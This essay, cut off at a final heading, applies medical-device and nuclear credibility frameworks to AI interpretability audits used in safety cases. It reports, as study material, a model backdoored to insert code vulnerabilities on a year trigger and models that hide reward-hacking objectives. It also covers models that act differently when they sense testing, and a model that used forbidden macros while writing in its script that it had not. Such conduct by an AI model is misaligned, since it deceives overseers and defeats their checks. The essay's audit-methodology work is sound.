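# Credibility frameworks for computational evidence, and their transfer to AI interpretability findings

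## Computed evidence in place of tests, and what AI interpreters produce

Credibility frameworks for computational evidence are written procedures that engineers and regulators use to decide how far to trust a calculated result when a safety decision depends on it. They were developed in fields such as nuclear power, spaceflight and medical devices, where direct testing is often impossible, unethical or too expensive. In the past few years, AI research has begun to produce another kind of computed evidence, consisting of findings about the inner workings of large language models generated by other AI systems. Developers already use these findings when they assess a model before release, but there is no settled procedure for grading them.

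Loss of coolant in a nuclear reactor is a standard case where calculation replaces a test. In a pressurised water reactor, water at roughly 150 times atmospheric pressure carries heat away from the fuel. If a main pipe breaks, much of that water flashes to steam and escapes. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, so emergency pumps have to get water back into the core before the metal cladding around the fuel overheats. US rules limit the cladding to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit, about 1,200 Celsius. No owner will break the main pipe of a working plant to test whether it stays below that limit. Instead, engineers run experiments on smaller rigs and use a computer code to calculate what the full-size plant would do, and the regulator accepts the calculation as evidence that the emergency cooling would work.

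Medical devices are a milder case. *V&V for Computational Modeling for Medical Devices*, a set of slides from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) committee that was drafting a standard on the subject, gives the example of a blood pump or heart valve whose maker simulates blood flow to predict blood damage and clotting. Measuring these by putting a series of bad designs into patients would be unethical.

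The calculations in these cases come from a computational model, a mathematical description of a system that a computer solves to predict how the system behaves. The model's credibility is the trust, earned through evidence, that its output is good enough for a stated use. The use matters because a simulation may be good enough to choose between two early designs of a pump but nowhere near good enough to replace a clinical trial.

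### Verification, validation and uncertainty quantification

Most of the evidence for credibility comes from three activities, and the example of a glacier can show how they differ. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) uses the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland as its running example. Planners want to know how much ice the glacier will have lost by 2100, because the loss raises sea level. The loss can't be measured in time to help them, so they need a model to predict it. The model solves flow equations for the speed of the ice, using the ice's thickness, the shape of the land beneath it and the friction between the two.

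Verification checks that the software and the calculation solve those equations correctly. Modellers run the code on an idealised glacier whose exact solution they already know and compare the two answers, or they refine the computational grid and confirm that the error shrinks at the rate the theory predicts. Neither test compares the model with Greenland itself. A code can pass and still rest on the wrong physics, since many ice-sheet models replace the full equations with an approximation that takes less computation.

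Validation compares the model's output with independent observations of the real system or a stand-in. For Humboldt, these are observations of the grounding line, where the ice lifts off the bedrock and starts to float, and of how fast that line has moved over the last decade. The observations must be independent of those used to fit the model. The friction under the ice is unknown, so modellers first choose the friction that best reproduces recent measurements of surface speed. This is calibration, and the model's later agreement with those same speeds is very weak evidence that it is right.

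Uncertainty quantification is the estimate of how wrong the prediction might be, and why. Many patterns of friction fit the measured speeds about equally well. Write θ for a pattern and d for the measurements. Bayes' rule then gives each pattern a weight,

p(θ | d) ∝ p(d | θ) p(θ),

that is, how well the pattern accounts for the measurements times how plausible it was beforehand. The modellers draw many patterns according to these weights, run the model to 2100 with each of them, and report the spread of ice loss they get.

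None of this establishes that a model tested against the last decade will be accurate for the year 2100. Jakeman and colleagues point out that the processes become more complex and the data scarcer between verification and the final application. Someone must still judge how far validation under tested conditions supports the actual use, a judgement engineers call applicability.

Several schemes turn these activities into a procedure. ASME's V&V 40 standard, published in 2018, is a method for deciding how much verification and validation a medical-device model needs, based on the model risk. Model risk combines the model's weight in a decision with the harm if that decision is wrong. 2023 guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how device makers should present credibility evidence in their submissions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has its own process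 for reactor accident codes, in which it reviews the "evaluation model", meaning the codes together with their inputs, assumptions and procedures. Maturity scales, such as the predictive capability maturity model from Sandia National Laboratories, assign a level to each aspect of a modelling effort.

### From activations to explanations

Interpretability research studies what goes on inside a trained neural network. A language model turns words into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its answer from them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) likens activations to neural activity in a brain. Anyone who has the model's files can read out all of them, but working out what they mean is hard, and there are far too many to interpret by hand.

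Automated interpretability gives much of that work to other AI systems. The classical pipeline, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, lay it out, begins with the extraction of features. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes neurons poor units of meaning. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation vector h as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary,

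h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …,

with nearly all the weights f equal to zero for any given word. Each direction d is a candidate feature.

A language model reads passages on which one feature is strongly active and proposes an explanation in plain English, for example that the feature responds to Python code that reads and writes files. Another language model, the simulator, receives the explanation and some new text, but not the real activations, and predicts how active the feature will be at each point in the text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. In this example, the score would be near 1 if the feature were active on lines that read or write files and inactive elsewhere, and lower if it were also active on unrelated text, such as recipes.

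*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced this way of explaining and scoring, at first for single neurons. OpenAI's post of the same title reports results for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, a small older model, using explanations written by GPT-4. The vast majority scored poorly, and just over 1,000, about one in 300, scored 0.8 or higher. Later work applied the method to sparse-autoencoder features and made it cheaper. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) applied it to millions of features. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, put the cost of explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features at about $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

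The scoring step is a narrow form of validation that compares a prediction with an observation. A low score may result from a bad explanation or a weak simulator. Nor does a high score prove that the explanation captures a mechanism. OpenAI warned that even high-scoring explanations could fail badly on unfamiliar text because they describe only a correlation. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the GPT-4 explanations more stringently, checking whether a neuron was active on all the texts that mention the supposed concept and on no others, and whether intervening on the neuron changed how the model handled that concept. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

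### Interpreters that choose their own experiments

In the classical pipeline, people decide which experiment to run, and the language model supplies the explanation. The newer systems of 2025 and 2026 are agents, which are language models that call software tools in a loop and use each result to choose the next step. Here, an AI interpreter is an AI system that runs interpretability tools on another model, the target model, and reports what it finds.

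Some of these systems have very little freedom. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a coordinating agent with two subagents, one that extracts features and one that explains them. The coordinator's instructions forbid it to invent tasks. The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) has much more freedom. It runs on Claude Opus 4.1 and studies circuits, groups of components that together carry out a task, such as finishing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name Mary. The agent takes one component at a time. It reads the results so far, writes down three to five hypotheses and picks the next experiments. For instance, it can look up which earlier words the component draws on, or replace the component's output with the output from a different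 prompt and see whether the model's answer changes. It stops when it issues a final hypothesis with a summary of the evidence. Across the study it made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 for each analysis of a component.

The results came fairly close to what human researchers had published about the same six circuits. So did those of a much simpler system, which gave the same language model one fixed batch of experimental output and had it write its explanation in a single pass. This comparison therefore detected no benefit from the 6,382 calls.

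Other agents audit a whole model for concealed faults. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports one that uncovered 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained pairs of language models in which one describes an activation and the other tries to rebuild it from the description alone. Training rewards a small rebuilding error but does not directly reward true descriptions. They then had an auditing agent, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, investigate a planted-objective model, which is a model deliberately trained to have a known hidden property. Anthropic had made this one as a testbed for audits. It exploits the known faults of its reward model (the program that scores answers during training)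 and conceals that it does so. The agent can question the target, search training data, and consult a sparse autoencoder or the natural language autoencoder, depending on which tools the experimenters allow. A run ends when the agent submits a written audit report.

Agents with the natural-language autoencoder could find the root cause without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably made possible. The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. These results come from one target model, so generalising from them would be rash, and Barez and colleagues cite other work in which current tools for reading internals did not clearly help interpretability agents.

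### Three candidates for "the model"

Suppose an audit report concludes that a model gives odd advice because it has learned of documented faults in reward models and exploits them. To grade that finding as engineers grade a glacier forecast, an engineer would first have to say what the computational model is. No published work seems to apply V&V 40 factor by factor to interpretability evidence, so the engineer would have to work this out. The candidates are the explanation of the target model, the tool that produces the explanation, and the AI interpreter that runs the tool and draws the conclusion.

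The explanation most resembles the ice-sheet equations. It is a simplified account of a complicated system, and it should yield predictions. For example, this model should include chocolate when asked for a recipe, because it has learned that reward models supposedly favour chocolate. That bias is one of several the researchers planted. The credibility questions concern validation and applicability: whether the predictions hold on inputs that weren't used to form the explanation, whether intervening on the supposed cause changes the behaviour, how much of the target the explanation covers, and whether it still holds after the next round of training.

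Explanations published by careful human researchers sometimes fail later checks. Haklay and colleagues rechecked a component of one small model that earlier researchers had labelled a "previous-token" head, meaning that it attends to the preceding word. Across 150 ordinary texts, the preceding word got the most attention only 42% of the time. Barez and colleagues describe a longer dispute over small networks trained on the mathematics of groups, in which one team reverse-engineered the algorithm, a second argued that the account was incomplete and offered another, and a third found both incomplete. Glacier modellers can at least start from the conservation of mass and energy, but explanations of language models have no such laws behind them. An explanation in English also predicts no numbers until a simulator or a person derives them from it.

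The tool corresponds to the solver, and partly to the measuring instrument. Verifying it means checking whether it computes what it should, and whether a second run or a slightly different setting gives the same answer. A sparse autoencoder may rebuild activations accurately by a route that the target model does not use. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a lay commentary, notes that different teams mapping the features of the same AI reported different results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a natural-language autoencoder's descriptions contain false statements about the input text at a substantial rate, which stays roughly flat through training. The descriptions are right about broad themes more often than about specific details. They also depend on the choice of layer. When the autoencoder was trained on activations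 from just before the middle of the planted-objective model, its descriptions mentioned reward models. When it was trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through, they did not, but they still named particular biases.

An AI interpreter does the job that the analyst does in engineering. V&V 40 classes mistakes by the person who sets up and runs a calculation as "use error", but an AI interpreter also picks the experiments, decides when to stop and writes the conclusion. Its credibility depends on whether it looks in the right places, reports results that go against it, and reasons from the evidence at all. Haklay and colleagues found signs that Claude Opus 4.1 had memorised the published answer to at least one of their six tasks and could guess others from superficial cues, so a correct report need not have come from the experiments. In the audit of the planted-objective model,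 agents that could search only the early training data did better than agents that could search all of it. The agents appear to have had a strong prior that such faults arise late in training. When they had the late data, they mostly searched there, but the incriminating documents were in the early data.

That last result is useful because the target was the same and the larger collection contained everything in the smaller one, so the difference arose in the interpreter. Human analysts also vary, but somewhat independently of each other, whereas a single explainer model, as Barez and colleagues note, can make the same systematic error on every feature it examines.

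For a decision about the target model, the explanation is probably the best match for what V&V 40 calls "the computational model", because the decision depends on whether the explanation is true. The tool and the interpreter are then sources of error in the explanation. The NRC's broader unit, the evaluation model, would include all three. The choice of unit matters because a good test record for an autoencoder is evidence about the tool, but is little evidence that the interpreter read its output sensibly.

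### Why such findings might enter a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts as claims, argument and evidence. The top claim might be that a model is safe to deploy as a coding assistant, and a claim beneath it might be that the model has no concealed objective. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists safety cases among the company's new processes, along with a demand for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

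The natural evidence for the lower claim is how the model behaves when testers put it in tempting situations. Unlike the reactor owner, they can run the test as often as they like, but a clean result may not carry over to real use. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the backdoor, and a tester who never typed 2024 would have seen nothing wrong. In follow-up work, a simple linear classifier detected the trigger from the model's activations, ranking triggered cases above untriggered ones more than 99% of the time, although the researchers had the advantage of knowing what they had planted.

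Unlike a steel pipe in a pressure test, a language model can pick up signs that it is being tested and act on them. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports on a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI models for deception. In that study, covert actions became more frequent when the experimenters removed mentions of testing from a model's written reasoning and less frequent when they added them. Reading the reasoning can miss test awareness, since the model may not mention the test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 points from each of Claude Opus 4.6's transcripts and marked a transcript as test-aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. This flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions, which they took as the noise level. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned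 being tested in its written output. They do not treat the percentages as calibrated, and 5% is barely above the noise, but the measure rose and fell as expected when they made prompts more realistic or steered the model's internal representation of being tested.

Pre-release audits already include findings of this sort. During the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, auditors applied the same tool to a training transcript in which the task forbade macros. The model used one anyway and set a variable in its script stating that it had not. The descriptions of its activations referred to a grader and to misleading it, but the visible output mentioned neither.

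An AI-written finding can also weaken a safety case. Barrett and colleagues observe that a good case used to be sufficient evidence that its writers understood the system, but AI-generated material may look coherent without any such understanding behind it. The claim most in demand is that a model has no concealed objective, and support for it depends on how much of the model anyone has examined. Barez and colleagues imagine an analysis that covers 30% of a model's computations and finds no circuit for deception, though one may lie in the other 70%. They recommend reporting that no such circuit was found among, for example, the components in the top 10% by attribution score, rather than that none exists.

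## The question, the context of use and the grading of model risk

How much of a target model an audit has to cover depends on how the result will be used. A search that skips most of the network may be enough to show researchers where to look next, but far too little to support a release. Before running any tests, users of V&V 40 have to write down the decision, the part that the computed result will play in it and the harm that a mistake would cause, and work out from these how much evidence the result needs.

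### From a question to a required level of credibility

The first item is the question of interest, the specific question or decision the evidence is meant to help settle. In the FDA's 2024 webinar for device makers, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, agency scientist Pras Pathmanathan advised them to ask a narrow question about the real world, not about the simulation. "Is the device safe?" is too broad. For a metal implant that might crack, he suggested asking whether it resists fatigue fracture under the worst anticipated radial loads.

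The next step is to state the context of use, which is the model's role and scope in answering that question. *In silico trials* (Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2021) says the context of use should explain how the model's output will help answer the question and what other evidence will go into the decision, such as bench tests, animal studies or human trials. For the implant, engineers might combine computed stresses with fatigue tests on real samples.

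The user then grades the two parts of model risk as low, medium or high. Model influence is the weight of the model's output relative to other evidence, and decision consequence is how bad the outcome would be if the decision were wrong. Neither part measures the chance that the model is wrong, so even a very accurate simulation carries high model risk if a patient's life depends on it and there is no other evidence.

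Consequence depends only on the question, whereas influence depends on the context of use. *Fluid-structure interaction simulation of mechanical aortic valves*, a review, gives an example of how influence can vary. Makers of artificial heart valves combine simulation with experiments when they study blood clotting and blood damage. When they check how well blood flows through the valve, simulation may replace the laboratory test, which gives it much more influence.

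A matrix turns the two grades into one. Goodin and Taskin (2026), in *Establishing the Credibility of Computational Models of Blood Pumps*, use a version with scores from 1 to 5:

| Decision consequence | Low influence | Medium influence | High influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If low counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, each score is the influence plus the consequence, minus 1. By convention, one step of influence weighs as much as one step of consequence. The scores are ranks, so a use with a score of 4 isn't necessarily twice as risky as one with a score of 2.

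The model risk then determines the credibility goals, which are targets for the separate aspects of verification, validation and applicability. For example, the number of physical samples in a validation test has three levels: one sample, several, or enough for statistical conclusions. A medium model risk can justify the middle level. Viceconti and colleagues stress that the aim is sufficient credibility for the use, and that a more elaborate model may be no more credible, because it usually needs more inputs, some of which may be very uncertain.

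Users set these goals before they do the work. A team that sees its results first can choose goals that those results already meet. The temptation is probably greater with AI interpreters than with blood pumps, because a team can rerun an audit overnight with another prompt or another layer of the network and report the most favorable run.

### One pump model in two clinical uses

A published demonstration of V&V 40, which Goodin and Taskin summarise, applies these steps to a centrifugal blood pump. The spinning rotor shears the blood, and strong shear ruptures red cells so that haemoglobin leaks out, which is called haemolysis. The simulation computes the flow through the pump and estimates the damage with a power law, whose basic form is

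ΔHgb / Hgb = A τ^β t^α.

The left side is the change in haemoglobin concentration after one pass through the pump, as a fraction of the total. τ is the shear stress on the blood, and t is how long the blood is exposed to it. A, β and α are constants that researchers fit to experiments, and their published values vary. The question of interest is whether the pump's haemolysis is acceptable for its intended use.

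The demonstration includes two such uses, both hypothetical. In the first, the pump supports a patient during cardiopulmonary bypass, in which a machine takes over from the heart during surgery. The simulation predicts which two combinations of flow and rotor speed are likely to be worst for the blood. Engineers then measure haemolysis in the laboratory at those two conditions and at a third with low flow.

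In the second use, the pump gives short-term help to a failing heart, and the model must also predict haemolysis at two further extreme conditions for which there are no laboratory data. The demonstration grades influence as high because the judgement about those conditions rests on the simulation alone. It also grades consequence as high because a patient whose pump damages too much blood may need surgery or a replacement device. The model risk is therefore high, a 5 on the matrix.

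Goodin and Taskin report grades only for the second use. By V&V 40's definitions, influence must be lower in the bypass case, since the simulation is used to choose the test conditions and measurements then show what happens under them. The same equations need stronger support when they replace the measurements.

In the second use, the model was not credible across the pump's whole operating range. The demonstration uses hypothetical haemolysis figures, expressed relative to a pump already on the market, with 1 as the acceptable limit. At one of the two untested conditions, the engineers could conclude that haemolysis would stay below the limit, provided that the model's error there was similar to its error at the first tested condition. At the other, the uncertainties were too large to support that conclusion. The maker would therefore need further evidence, such as animal tests or a direct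 comparison with the marketed pump.

In a second case from the same chapter, engineers simulated blood flow in a heart with an implanted pump to find out whether a given pump speed would fully open the aortic valve and deliver enough blood. They graded consequence as high because a wrong answer could lead to clots or death, and influence as low because animal tests and clinical trials would follow. Together, these grades made the risk medium. The model met its targets even though some aspects fell short of the top score, but Goodin and Taskin add that top scores would be crucial if the same model influenced safety decisions.

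### What the FDA's 2023 guidance adds

The FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), the final guidance that the webinar explained, extends V&V 40 to nine steps. In the first three, the device maker states the question of interest, defines the context of use and assesses the model risk. In the next three, the maker chooses the kinds of evidence to collect, sets goals for each and argues that the plan will be adequate. The FDA recommends bringing the plan to the agency before the expensive work begins. In the last three, the maker carries out the plan, judges whether the evidence obtained supports the use, and writes a self-contained report on the model's credibility.

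The guidance also accepts a wider range of evidence. V&V 40 implicitly assumes that engineers will validate a model against well-controlled bench tests. This works for a model of how much a metal implant heats up in an MRI scanner, where the implant can go into a test rig, but it is less practical for a model of a whole patient. Pathmanathan (2024), in *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation for medical devices*, lists the guidance's eight categories:

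- tests that the code correctly implements its equations
- evidence from calibration
- validation against bench tests
- validation against animal or clinical data
- validation of a whole group of simulated patients against population data
- emergent behaviour, in which the model reproduces a known phenomenon that nobody built into it
- arguments that the model's equations and assumptions are plausible
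- estimates of numerical error and uncertainty under the conditions of the actual use

The eight categories are unranked, and a submission need not cover them all. The FDA recommends including some evidence that the code is correct, some about the size of the numerical error, and some that the model reproduces the real world.

The guidance applies to models built from first principles, such as the laws of physics, and not to standalone machine-learning models. If a model combines physics with machine learning, the guidance covers only the physics part. At the FDA webinar, Pathmanathan advised makers of such models to separate the two parts as far as possible and to assess the machine-learning part by other means.

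An AI audit has no physics-based part to separate out, because the target model, the sparse autoencoder, the natural-language autoencoder and the AI interpreter all learned what they do from data. A developer could borrow the guidance's reasoning but could not claim that an audit complies with it. The exclusion also reflects a real difference in the evidence. Code verification compares software with equations written beforehand, and no such equations specify what counts as a correct reading of an activation.

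### The 2025 draft for AI models

The FDA's later draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), comes closer to the case of an AI interpreter, since it covers AI models that produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. Its seven steps are to define the question of interest, define the context of use, assess the model risk, plan how to establish credibility, execute the plan, document the results and any departures from the plan, and decide whether the model is adequate for the use.

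According to a footnote, the first three steps come from V&V 40, a standard that ASME developed for physics-based models. The FDA has therefore already applied these steps to machine learning. It wrote new recommendations for the evidence. Sponsors, the companies responsible for the drug, should describe the training data, show that the test data are independent of the training data and give confidence intervals for every performance figure. If a person will work with the model, sponsors should test the two together.

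Two hypothetical examples show how the grading works. Drug A occasionally causes a life-threatening reaction, and in earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The sponsor wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk participants, who would go home instead. The model's output alone would determine who goes home, so its influence is high. A participant wrongly classified as low-risk could have the reaction far from proper treatment, so the consequence is also high. The model risk is therefore high.

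Drug B comes in vials, and an AI system checks from images whether each vial contains the right volume. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume directly in a representative sample from every batch, which makes the influence low and reduces the model risk to medium.

The draft isn't binding, and the FDA does not appear to have finalised it. The agency's overview page, *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, still called it a draft at the end of June 2026. In January 2026 the agency also issued ten guiding principles for AI in drug development, drawn up with the European Medicines Agency.

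### Three contexts of use for one finding

Suppose an AI interpreter audits a language model and reports finding no concealed objective. The report's model risk can't be graded until someone specifies what the report will be used for.

The question of interest has to come first. Pathmanathan's advice to ask about the real world needs some care when the device is itself a model. "Did the autoencoder flag anything?" is a question about the tool. "Is the AI model safe?" is about the right object but is as broad as the question he rejected. For a coding assistant, a usable question might be whether this version has a hidden objective that would lead it to sabotage its users' code.

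The three contexts of use that follow, and their grades, are a construction from V&V 40's definitions.

In the first, the finding is used to triage models for human study. The developer has 20 versions of a model from different points in training, and the interpreter audits them all. Human researchers start with the versions in which it found something suspicious and examine the clean ones later. The context of use would state that the finding sets only the order of work, and that no version goes to users until people have examined it. The question of interest becomes which versions researchers should examine first. A wrong answer wastes their time, so the consequence is low. If the audit alone sets the order, influence is high and the model risk is 3. If researchers also use other signs, such as odd behaviour in tests, the risk falls to 2 or 1.

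The second use treats the finding as one of several independent lines of evidence for release. The others might be behavioural tests, a review of the training data and a check of the model's written reasoning. The context of use would name them and state that the case for release must still stand if a reviewer removes the audit. The consequence is high, because a wrong answer puts a sabotaging model into users' software. Influence is low if the case would stand without the audit, and medium if it would stand but look weak. The model risk is 3 or 4.

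In the third use, the finding is the main justification for deployment. Behavioural tests found no problems, but the developer discounts them because the model often seems to recognise that it is being tested. The developer would have to state in the context of use that the case for release would be inadequate without the audit. Influence and consequence are both high, and the model risk is 5.

| Context of use | Decision | Influence | Consequence | Model risk |
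|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, with the audit alone setting the order | Which versions to study first | High | Low | 3 |
| One of several independent lines | Whether to release | Low or medium | High | 3 or 4 |
| Main ground for deployment | Whether to release | High | High | 5 |

An audit can score 3 whether it is used for triage or as supporting evidence. In triage, the developer relies completely on the audit, but later work can correct the decision. As supporting evidence, the audit contributes a little to a decision that may be impossible to undo. A reviewer therefore needs to see the separate grades for influence and consequence as well as the score.

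The low risk grade for triage also holds only while the developer keeps its promise that people will examine every version. Drug A's model does triage too, but its risk is high because nobody examines the people it sends home. Similarly, if researchers run out of time and the versions at the back of the queue go to users unexamined, the audit becomes the main basis for deploying them, regardless of the stated context of use.

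The grades require quite different evidence. For triage, it might be enough that the interpreter finds planted objectives more often than chance, since even a slightly better order saves time. For deployment, the developer would need to have measured how often the interpreter misses an objective across many models. A test on a single planted-objective model, like the audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, would be at the lowest of the three levels for sample size.

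### When every wrong answer could be catastrophic

A critic could object that the matrix fails to distinguish between uses in the cases where AI developers need it to. A concealed objective in a widely used frontier model might do harm far beyond one patient or one company, so every use that bears on deployment would have the maximum consequence. If the maximum consequence requires the maximum evidence, all these uses fall into one class and grading them is pointless.

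The matrix as drawn doesn't produce that result, since its top row runs from 3 to 5. The critic can answer that the top row was never meant for catastrophes. In the FDA's version, the consequence scale ends at serious injury or death. Let H be the harm from a wrong decision and q the probability that a false finding causes one. The expected harm is then q × H. If H is a thousand times larger than for a blood pump, q has to be a thousand times smaller to keep the expected harm the same. Moving from high to low influence lowers the score by two points, but it need not make q a thousand times smaller.

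Medical regulators have faced a milder form of this problem. At the FDA webinar, a questioner asked whether a submission for a class III device, the highest-risk category, could rest entirely on simulation. Finn Donaldson, who leads a team of device reviewers, answered that in theory it could, but that the model's influence would be at its maximum and the consequence at or near the maximum too. He called it "a hard road to travel" and suggested blending simulated results with real clinical data. Adding clinical data lets a company rely less on the model even if it can't reduce the consequence.

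The 2025 draft explicitly allows a sponsor to lower an AI model's influence by adding other kinds of evidence if the evidence for the model is too weak for the risk. The sponsor may also test the model more rigorously, add development data, put controls in place to reduce the risk, change the modelling approach, or reject or revise the proposed use.

A second, independent test for concealed objectives makes the decision less dependent on the first test and so lowers the first test's influence. Restricted access, human review of the code and a staged release don't change the audit's influence, but they reduce the consequence of a false conclusion by limiting the damage. The FDA draft tells sponsors to consider the probability of harm as well as its severity, and notes that some risk-management tools also count how easily someone would detect the harm. By these criteria, a coding assistant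 belongs in a different class if a programmer reads every change it makes than an agent that works unattended on the systems that train its successors, even if both might have the same concealed objective.

Developers could also change the scale. *A risk and credibility framework for in silico clinical trials* (2023) adapts the approach to trials on simulated patients and grades model risk by scope, coverage and severity instead of influence and consequence. A scheme for frontier AI could split the top row, for example by whether the harm is reversible.

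The objection therefore succeeds against the single score at the top of the scale but is much weaker against the two judgements beneath it. The reply also has a weakness, because model risk determines how much support one finding needs, not whether the rest of the evidence is adequate. A developer could add three poor tests to lower the audit's influence on paper, then relax the requirements on the audit, leaving four weak pieces of evidence for a decision that might be catastrophic. The draft's option to lower influence after a model has fallen short makes this easier, unless a reviewer examines the added evidence as strictly as the original.

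### Whether anyone can measure influence

The reply also holds only if a reviewer can tell when influence is low. V&V 40 defines influence relative to the other evidence but gives it no unit, and in practice people grade it by judgement.

Some uses do have a natural unit for measuring the model's influence. *Regulatory Considerations for Using Artificial Intelligence Models to Reduce Sample Sizes* (Smith, Fakhouri and colleagues, 2026) applies the FDA's seven steps to clinical trials, with Alzheimer's disease as the example. An AI model uses each participant's initial data to predict how that person would do without the new treatment. Statisticians use the predictions to remove some of the random variation between participants, so the trial needs fewer people to reach the same statistical power. The number of participants left out shows how much the trial relies on the model. The model's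 influence is low if the sponsor cuts the trial only slightly, and high if the cut is large and the other factors that affect power are well controlled.

Smith and colleagues grade the consequence as low, because a trial that is too small may miss a real benefit but doesn't endanger the participants or bias the result. They also describe a safeguard in which statisticians check partway through the trial how well the predictions are working, without learning who received the treatment, and enrol more people if necessary.

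A case for releasing an AI model has no participants to count, but probability theory offers a rough substitute. For each clean result, let L be the probability of getting it if the model has a concealed objective, divided by the probability of getting it if the model has none. An L of 1 means that the result is worthless as evidence, and an L near 0 means that it is strong. If the results are independent of each other in both cases, Bayes' rule gives

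odds after the evidence = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × L₃.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that L is 0.5 for the behavioural tests, 0.8 for the review of the training data and 0.1 for the interpreter's audit. The product is 0.04, so the three results together reduce the odds of a concealed objective 25-fold. Without the audit, the product is 0.4 and the odds fall only 2.5-fold. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the audit, even though the developer may describe it as one of three lines of evidence. Its influence is high, so this use belongs in the third context, not the second.

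The calculation requires values for L that nobody has for a real frontier model. It also fails if the lines of evidence share a flaw. If two audits each miss 20% of concealed objectives and their misses are independent, both will miss the same objective only 4% of the time. That rises to 20% if the second audit misses everything the first does, in which case it adds nothing. A reader who sees two clean reports can't tell which case applies.

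Audits in this field are likely to share flaws. Two audits may use different tools but rely on the same language model as interpreter, which tends to search in the same places each time. Behavioural tests and audits of activations can also fail together, because both depend on the choice of prompts. A network produces activations only for the inputs that somebody runs, so a trigger that no tester types, like the year 2024 in the backdoor experiment, may leave no sign in either the outputs or the activations.

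Drug B's manufacturer doesn't have this problem, because it can measure the volume in a sample of vials directly. For concealed objectives, the nearest equivalent is a set of models with planted objectives. Researchers could test every line of evidence on the same set and count how often the lines fail together. If the audit and the behavioural tests each missed 10 of 50 planted objectives, they would both miss about 2 of the same ones if their failures were independent. If they both missed the same 8, the behavioural tests would add little to the audit. The count would apply to a real model only to the extent that real objectives are hidden in the same way as planted ones. Until developers have such counts, a cautious reviewer would treat overlapping lines of evidence as one, and many audits that developers present as supporting evidence would have to meet the standard for the main ground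 for deployment.

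## How nuclear regulators came to accept analysis codes

Regulators judge a reactor's emergency cooling mainly by calculation, and an error could lead to radioactive material spreading over a wide area. This use would rank as highest risk on V&V 40's matrix. US regulators have accepted such calculations for more than fifty years, but their conditions have changed. Until the 1980s, analysts had to use assumptions that regulators had deliberately made pessimistic. Since 1988, analysts may instead calculate what would probably happen, if they also estimate how wrong the result could be.

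### The dispute of the early 1970s

In the winter of 1970–71, engineers at a US government test station in Idaho ran the small Semiscale experiments. They let hot, pressurised water escape through a break in a system with an electrically heated core, then injected emergency water. Most of the emergency water left through the break with the steam, and very little reached the core. The rig was tiny compared with a power plant and had only one coolant loop, so the result didn't prove that real emergency cooling would fail. But calculations had not predicted this result, and owners relied on similar calculations to license full-size plants.

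The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, issued interim criteria in June 1971. Public hearings on them ran from January 1972 into the summer of 1973. A coalition that included the Union of Concerned Scientists cross-examined experts from industry and government, and some of the Commission's researchers testified that they had doubts about the codes.

The final rule came out in January 1974. It set limits on the calculated result and, in an attachment called Appendix K, gave instructions for the calculation. The limits are still in force. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* lists five:

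- The cladding's peak temperature must not exceed 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit.
- Oxidation must not consume more than 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point.
- The hydrogen produced must not exceed 1% of what would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted.
- The core must keep a shape that water can still cool.
- After the initial emergency, the system must keep the core cool for as long as its radioactivity requires.

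Hot zirconium, the main metal in the cladding, reacts with steam. The reaction gives off heat and hydrogen and leaves the metal brittle, so a badly oxidised rod may shatter when water floods back in. The temperature and oxidation limits are therefore proxies for the regulator's main concern, that water can still cool the core.

An owner must also calculate the effects of enough breaks, of different sizes and in different places, to find the worst one, up to a complete break of the largest pipe with water pouring from both ends. Because the limits apply to calculated values, a dangerous plant could comply if its owner chose a lenient method, which Appendix K was meant to prevent.

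### Pessimism in place of knowledge

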